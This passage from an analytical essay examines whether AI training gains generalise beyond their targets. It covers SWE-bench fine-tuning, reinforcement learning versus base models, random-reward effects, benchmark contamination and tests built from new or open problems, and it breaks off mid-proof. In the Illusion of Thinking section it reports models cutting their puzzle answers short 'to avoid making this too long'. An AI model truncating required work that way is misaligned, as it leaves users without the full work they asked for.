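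The researchers, most of them at the software company JetBrains, built their tests from Django, a framework for building websites. Django supplies 46 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark. If training for SWE-bench improves coding in general, it should also help with other tasks in Django. In one test the model writes the body of a method (a small named unit of code) from a description, in another it completes a half-written method, and in a third it finds and repairs a broken one. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

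The table shows how seven publicly available models trained for SWE-bench differ from the models they started from, in percentage points:

| Model | SWE-bench | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
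| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 scores fell and 10 rose. The researchers conclude that the training produced specialists. This is the clearest case so far of large gains that stay almost entirely within the task the models were trained on.

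Six of the ten gains, however, were on the task of writing methods, where every model except SWE-agent-LM-7B improved. Those six models gained 2.6 points on average, compared with 26 on SWE-bench, so perhaps a tenth of the improvement carried over. Even that is uncertain, because with 359 test problems, differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, and four of the six started from the same base model. If that base model scored slightly low by chance, all four would appear to have improved.

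The repair results are more surprising, because repairing a broken method seems closer to SWE-bench than writing a new one. The test conditions may explain some of the decline. On SWE-bench a model usually works inside a harness that lets it search files, run tests and try again, whereas Shibaev and colleagues gave the models a single prompt and allowed one answer. A model that has learned to solve problems step by step with tools may be worse when it has to answer at once. OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to follow the instructions at all, but most of the others kept to the required format and still didn't improve.

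To control the training themselves, the researchers also fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, separately on each of the three Django tasks. All six resulting versions improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On tasks they weren't trained on, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. For example, training the smaller model to repair methods raised its repair score from 17.8 to 41.0 but left its LiveCodeBench score practically unchanged. Like Spiesberger and colleagues in their controlled runs, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and training all the parameters might produce a different amount of transfer.

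These results support the contingent account for small and mid-sized models trained on one kind of task. Shibaev and colleagues don't extend it to the leading models. They accept that successive generations of those models have improved at many kinds of coding, and they regard gains across a broad range of benchmarks, including some outside coding, as stronger evidence of general progress. The leading developers also train on far more varied tasks, and in the Apple experiments variety began to help only after the fifth benchmark.

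A leading developer could measure transfer directly by training two versions of its next model, one with its full set of practice environments and one without any that involve spreadsheets, for example. The second version would get extra practice of other kinds to keep training time equal. If the first version scored 20 points higher than the previous model on spreadsheet work and the second scored 15 points higher, three quarters of the gain would have come from something other than practice with spreadsheets. Both versions could start from the same pretrained model, so the developer wouldn't need to repeat the pretraining. It would need to let someone outside the company check which environments it had left out.

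## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what was there

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more likely to give good answers that it already gave occasionally. Leaving spreadsheet tasks out of the training would show how far training on other tasks carries over to spreadsheets, but it would not distinguish between these two possibilities. The difference matters for forecasts if SemiAnalysis is right about how much reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's recent models, because a method that only brings out existing ability should eventually stop producing gains.

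Researchers mostly study this question through *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. For each problem, the training program samples several answers, say 16, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code on tests. GRPO, a popular training method, then compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so training makes the 4 correct answers more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

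Reinforcement learning trains a model on grades for its own attempts, not on worked solutions. Each update strengthens something the model has already done at least once, but many small updates can together produce new behavior. After a thousand updates, a model may regularly write answers that it would almost never have written at the start, and later updates build on those. Go programs trained by reinforcement learning found strategies that nobody had taught them.

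### Counting attempts with pass@k

To find out what a model could already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average of this figure over its problems. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a single attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on 60 per cent of the problems and no chance on the rest.

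| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 46 attempts, and with 256 it solves practically every problem, including the four that the trained model never solves. In this example, training made success much more frequent on six problems and eliminated it on the other four, and it produced no solution that the base model couldn't reach.

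The trained model's lead still has value, because a person can only benefit from 256 attempts if they can tell which one is right. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that automatically, so for them the lead is little more than a convenience. A lawyer who needs a contract has no such tests, and recognising the one good draft in 256 itself takes ability. Reliability also matters more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes ten steps in a row in 35 per cent of its attempts. At 2 per cent per step, it would do so about once in 10^17 attempts.

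Lucky guesses can also produce a crossing. Answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers less varied, so a trained model that can't solve a problem may keep repeating the same wrong number. The base model's wrong answers are more scattered, so it may overtake the trained model by chance on problems that neither can solve.

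### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, most of them with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In maths, programming and problems with pictures, the trained versions did better when they had one attempt or a few, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

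To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind those to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. On AIME 2024, it had done so for five of six problems, not counting a seventh that the researchers couldn't settle. These numbers are small, but the base models also overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck, so guessing doesn't explain the pattern.

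The models trained with reinforcement learning solved hardly any problems that their base models never solved. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, improved results no matter how many attempts the models were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that a base model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning can achieve. They left open whether longer training, better exploration or practice with many steps of interaction could overcome that limit.

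A later, smaller experiment had much the same result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. But 23.5 per cent of its single sampled attempts at these problems were already correct, so they were not far beyond its ability to begin with.

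On harder problems, reinforcement learning can raise a model's success over many attempts as well as on one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, success on a single attempt rose but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the base models rarely succeeded, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent over 1,024. Cheng and colleagues cite a similar result from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, in which prolonged training broadened the range of problems a model could solve.

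Outside help can also raise the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for several base models. Since the teacher supplied reasoning that the model lacked, the gain looks partly like distillation.

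Even a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy. If a base model uses the only strategy that works on a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. Training that raises the frequency to once in 100 makes success practically certain without adding a strategy. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a change in how often a model chooses each strategy is enough to explain either a rise or a fall in pass@1024. The score rises if training favours rare strategies that work, and falls if training suppresses strategies that some problems need.

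They also compared the strategies directly, on 240 questions with 16 answers from each version of Qwen. The average number of different strategies per question was 3.24 for the base model and 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that such a strategy is new, because one that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method. The base model had used binary search on another question in the same study, so it was evidently already able to use the method, even though it didn't do so here.

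The claim that an ability was already in the base model needs a limit on the search, as does the claim that some prompt would always work. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually write any solution, and, as Yue and colleagues point out, so would a program that picks words at random. Anyone who says that reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability should therefore state in advance how many attempts the base model gets.

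### New skills made from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment in which they knew beforehand what the model could do. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes doubled letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "hello" gives "helo" and then "oleh". They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16 and taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one does. Pretraining can't have included these problems, because the names meant nothing before the experiment.

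Copies of the model then went through different reinforcement learning. One copy practised only single functions and reached about 90 per cent on them. If its only mistakes were in individual steps, it should have solved roughly 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of problems with three functions in a row. It solved almost none, so it evidently lacked the skill of combining functions.

Another copy practised problems with two functions. It then solved about 30 per cent of three-function problems and 15 per cent of four-function problems, though it had practised neither kind and the test used functions absent from its reinforcement learning. A third copy learned by imitating correct solutions to the same two-function problems, and it never solved more than 2.6 per cent of the three-function problems. Both the feedback on the model's own attempts and the choice of problems seem to have mattered.

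The pass@k results also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On five-function problems, a copy that had practised combinations led the untrained copy by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 at 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, which the untrained copy could often solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier studies found no new skills because they used problems the base models could already solve.

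Some of the new skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A copy that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions but not on Countdown, such a copy solved 35 per cent. It solved only about 6 per cent of puzzles with four numbers, and a copy that had never learned the basics failed completely.

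Other studies narrow down when this works. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of maths skills separately and mostly failed at problems that required both, like the copy that practised single functions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model learned to solve problems with three to five parts if it had seen examples of two-part problems before reinforcement learning. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, even though it had the separate skills and practised the combined problems. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with the string experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Llama had seen many nested functions in ordinary code before Yuan and colleagues began.

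The benefit also extends to more natural problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After training on such pairs, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 78 per cent of chains of three problems, compared with 58 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 69 and 40 per cent.

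*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write simulations of moving objects. After training, they solved 60 to 70 per cent of tasks that combined familiar features in unfamiliar ways, up from almost none, but success stayed near zero when the objects moved in a qualitatively new way. *OMEGA* also found almost no success on most problems that required a new strategy. So I think reinforcement learning does add ability, at least in combining known skills. The evidence that it leads language models to new basic methods is much weaker, though these experiments used fairly small models.

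### Gains from random rewards

A rise in scores is poor evidence of learning if useless feedback produces most of the same rise. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

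Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination. When they gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark published after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced any. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards led to steady improvement and random ones didn't.

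They also describe how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. GRPO uses *clipping* to limit how far one round of updates can change a word's probability, typically to 20 per cent either way. Under random rewards, the updates raise a word's probability about as often as they lower it. Clipping adds a slight correction that pulls the probability back when it has moved beyond a limit. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the correction at the lower limit can apply, and it raises the probability, so words that were already likely become more likely. On this account, a memorised solution consists mostly of such words.

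Shao and colleagues agree about clipping but think it strengthens Qwen's habit of reasoning in code, which helps with maths. A third group, which *Checking the Checkers* also cites, finds the effect of clipping too small to matter. They credit the strength of the model instead, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes that could be rewarded by accident.

Some of Qwen's gain probably didn't reflect better maths. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models scored much worse on questions wrapped in the official chat format. Much of the apparent progress during training was the model returning to the score it could get without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same base model given a good prompt and a few worked examples, neither of which requires further training. That comparison separates usability gains from the other kinds.

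But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on freshly generated problems. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining on general text and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add carefully chosen, task-focused material. When both versions learned from the same stored answers, produced by the later version, with the same random rewards, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9.

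In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs improved from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23 per cent. Random rewards can't have taught the model any maths, so they must have brought out something it had learned earlier. It most likely learned this from the task-focused material, which would make the result a case of training on the test task.

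Results from the best run overstate the effect, because choosing that run requires the correct answers. In one set of 16 runs, the best rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. This may be why Wu and colleagues, who looked for steady improvement, found none. Still, the starting score is a poor guide to what training can bring out. Two versions of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5 per cent of the problems at the start, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 per cent.

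### Whether training in maths helps elsewhere

Whether a skill is new is a separate question from how far it spreads. If reinforcement learning on maths brings out a model's existing habit of checking its work, and the model then does the same in physics and law, the gain is general. A new skill can also be useful only for string puzzles.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that many of those that did well in maths had not improved in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally carried over more of their gains than those that had learned by imitating solutions. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in both ways. The imitating version learned from solutions by a larger Qwen model. These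 are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

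Every score in the table rose with reinforcement learning. The 11-point gain in programming is hard to explain as practice for the test, since the model practised only maths. The version trained by imitation did nearly as well in maths, but its scores fell in programming and in following instructions.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a *transferability index*, the average relative gain in other fields divided by the average relative gain in maths. For other kinds of reasoning, they report an index of about 80 per cent for the reinforcement learning version. Most of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the index calculated from the published scores is about 15 per cent. The imitating version improved just as much in planning, so the base model may have scored low because it wasn't answering in the expected form.

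Cheng and colleagues, who used the same collection of maths problems, found that the effects of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the model. Both Qwen and Gemma improved in maths, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every task. This is the most thorough recent comparison, but its models had only 12 and 14 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens at the scale of the leading models.

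Training on several fields at once may matter more than which single field is chosen. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on each of six fields separately with training on a random mixture of them. The fields varied sharply in how much training on one helped with the others, but the mixture gave better results in all six than training on any single field. A schedule that favoured fields where training also helped the others did better still. Because the mixture included all six fields, the result shows that they help one another but not how much they would help with a seventh.

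## Tests built from new problems

Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, so they usually test for general ability with questions the models weren't trained on. Questions can be new to different degrees. A tester can change the numbers in an old problem, write a fresh problem of a familiar type, keep a set of puzzles secret, or ask something nobody has ever answered. The newer the question, the fewer explanations there are for a success other than general ability.

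### Public tests of software repair

SWE-bench Verified offers little guarantee that its problems are new to a model, because its 500 software repairs come from public projects and the programmers' original fixes are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it.

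OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as the name of a new function. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

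The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and failed every flawed one would score about 84 per cent. The best score was already 80.9 per cent, so there was little room for real improvement.

The flawed problems can also help detect exposure, since a model has little chance of guessing an arbitrary name that the description doesn't contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered that too, so this doesn't prove that the model had seen the test problem. But the 31 problems are worth 6.2 points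 on the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous six months.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers directly by having GPT-5 try different prompts on three other models, over 15 turns per problem. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and fix from little more than its identification number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced fixes from short hints. Models from three developers had therefore been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorised, so its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the test is plausible but goes beyond the evidence it presented.

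OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated review followed by a researcher's judgment found that 27.4 per cent of the tasks were broken, and a separate review by software engineers found that 34.1 per cent were.

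Broken tasks can lower a score or raise it. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let an incomplete solution pass. Another 25 per cent or so had faults that could make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 75 per cent, but the best model scored 80.3. It must have passed some of the faulty tasks, perhaps by following the project's usual conventions, by luck or by remembering the original code.

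A good score on a public test like this could still come from remembered answers, practice on similar tasks or faulty marking. A rise of 57 points in eight months probably includes some real progress in software work, but we can't tell how much from the score.

### Familiar problems with new details

Changing the details of a problem makes a remembered answer useless. Two studies from 2024 did this with GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later used in their fine-tuning experiments.

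*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers matched them to the older GSM8K problems in features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. A model that did much better on the old problems than on the new ones had probably learned something specific to the old set. The largest drop in accuracy was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later one. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and some from Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

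So the leading models weren't relying much on remembered GSM8K answers. But the new problems were designed to be as similar as possible to the old ones, so a model that had practised 600,000 school maths problems would do well on both sets even if the practice helped it with nothing else. GSM1k can rule out memorised answers, but it can't distinguish a general gain from one confined to school maths.

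For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that understands how to solve a problem should do about equally well on every version. But scores varied between sets of versions, and most models did somewhat worse than on the originals, though the strongest lost very little. The small drops are weak evidence of memorisation. The original scores rest on only 100 questions, so a model with 90 per cent accuracy could be off by 3 points through chance alone. Larger numbers also make arithmetic harder.

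Adding an irrelevant remark caused much larger drops. One question asks how many kiwis a boy has picked and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5 points. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so the models may have learned to use every number they were given. This habit would help on the benchmark but cause mistakes in ordinary life, where most of the numbers in a document are irrelevant to the question.

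Neither study provides much evidence about the models of 2026. Some models now prove open conjectures, so they can evidently handle unfamiliar numbers, but an irrelevant remark might still mislead them.

Another way to alter a familiar problem is to make it bigger. Apple researchers did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same or closely related models, giving both the same amount of computation. The standard models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. The researchers concluded that reasoning models can handle harder puzzles before failing but have the same basic limitation.

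The reply *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the test. Some of the hardest puzzles were impossible. In one, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, and with six or more pairs and a boat for three there is no solution, so every model was bound to fail. The Tower of Hanoi also requires enormously long answers. Moving *N* discs takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, and the reply estimates about 10 tokens (fragments of text) per move. The last column below adds an invented model that gets each move right with a probability of 99.9 per cent:

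| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The researchers had set a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is too few for a full list of moves for 13 discs. But most models failed before 9 discs, where the answer would easily have fitted. The revised version of the *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* acknowledges this and instead attributes the failures to models cutting their answers short, which they wrote was "to avoid making this too long". A model that stops early still hasn't followed the instructions, but that doesn't mean it failed to find the method.

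The reply also points out that the models could write a short program that solves the puzzle. That is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the program is widely available online. Answer length is a less plausible explanation for another of Apple's results. A model that could produce 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi failed at a solvable river crossing that needs only 11. The researchers suspected that the web contains few worked examples of larger river crossings. If so, familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the length of the solution, as a sceptic would expect.

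As the table shows, a model with a small, constant error rate would go from usually right to almost always wrong with a few extra discs, so the collapse to zero doesn't by itself show a fundamental limit.

### Puzzles and problems kept private

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of puzzles for practice and withholds others for testing.

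For years language models did badly on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4o managed about 5 per cent. In December 2024 ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the 400 public training puzzles. This was allowed, since ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training. The training can't have supplied the rules behind the test puzzles, but it may have taught the model what kinds of rule to look for. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not say how much the training had contributed to the scores.

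ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules, and added ones that combine several rules or in which a rule depends on the context. They tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. A leading model scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and by July 2026 the figure was 92.5 per cent.

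An enthusiast can call this rise a gain in general ability, because the puzzles were difficult for models and easy for people, the test items were unpublished, and models learned to solve them within fourteen months. A sceptic can answer that only the individual puzzles were new. The format had been public since 2019, so developers could have trained privately on artificial puzzles of the same kind. If they did, the test would fail Chollet's developer-aware standard.

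Training on similar puzzles clearly helps. A team from Nvidia won ARC Prize's 2025 competition with a model of only 4 billion parameters, trained largely on artificial puzzles and then trained further during the test. It solved 24 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several times the score of much larger models from earlier that year. ARC Prize also found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the right colour for a number in its reasoning, although the test software gives models the grids as numbers and doesn't mention colours. The model must have been trained on enough ARC material to recognise the format.

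Neither observation explains the whole climb to 92.5 per cent. I think the rise shows that models became much better at inferring rules from examples in grids, but not how far this improvement extends beyond grids. One inexpensive test would be to present the same unpublished puzzles in a form that nobody has trained on, such as arrangements of furniture described in words, after checking that people can still solve them. A large drop in scores would suggest that practice with the format had raised the original results. ARC Prize has moved to a different kind of task with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games.

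FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch AI, also relies on secrecy. OpenAI paid for it, which complicates comparisons between OpenAI's models and others. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing in the hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Anyone can therefore check whether an OpenAI model does better on the problems OpenAI could see. This check was weak at first because GPT-5 Pro solved only eight problems over two runs, so few that even a lopsided split could be luck. Newer models have solved far more, enough for a useful comparison.

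The First Proof project does not require trusting a developer with the answers. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and sent the results to expert referees, who passed at least one answer on seven of the problems. Failures are also informative because every problem has a known solution of moderate length.

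If a model passes a private test, it can't have memorised the answers, as long as the organisers kept them private. It may still have been trained extensively on that type of problem.

### Problems without a known answer

An open problem offers a stronger guarantee against leaked answers, since no answer exists yet. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In late 2025 hobbyists began giving them to language models in large numbers.

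Some of the early successes were on problems listed as open that had already been solved, so the solutions could have been in a model's training data. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning in 2025. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked as open and reported four new solutions and nine old ones that the website had missed.

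Announcements also leave out failures, so Adamczewski and Bloom set up a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Most had received a lot of attention from mathematicians, so a forgotten solution is less likely.

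The model has to write its proof in *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics in which software checks every step. It can prove or disprove the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. No human helped them.

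Five models took the test in August 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets or a different setup, and over all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Outcome | Fixed-budget run | All attempts | Cost of each solution |
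|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | Over budget | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | Solved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | Solved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | – | Not solved | 0 of 172 | – |

The remaining seven conjectures had at most one completed attempt, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of them.

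The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solution. The 3 per cent is the right figure for comparing models, because every model ran under the same conditions. The five solutions are a better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do with more money and several tries, but 5 out of 68 isn't a comparable score.

The repeated attempts make the difference between two solutions and none convincing, although it would normally be far too small to rank the models. On problems 74 and 126, GPT-6 Astra succeeded ten times out of ten, each time for less than $300, while the other four models had one attempt at each problem and failed all eight. But GPT-6 Astra failed 172 times in a row on the 56 harder conjectures, so its average chance of success on them was probably below about 2 per cent per attempt. It solved a few problems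 reliably but made no visible progress on most, so a bigger budget may help less than its five successes suggest.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

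### Why known methods may be enough

An unsolved problem doesn't always need a new kind of idea. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, even a famous problem may be solvable with an existing method, given a small change that everyone had missed.

The solution to problem 548 is a good example. A *graph* is a set of points, some joined by lines called edges, and a *tree* is a connected graph without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges must contain every tree with *k* points. Mathematicians had proved many special cases but not the whole conjecture.

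GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the same things in two ways. Take a graph with *m* edges and write its points in some order. Then pick a later position in the list whose point is joined by an edge to the first point. Over all possible orders, the number of such choices is exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. The proof then shows, by building the tree up step by step, that a graph without the tree allows at most (*k* − 2)*n*! choices. So:

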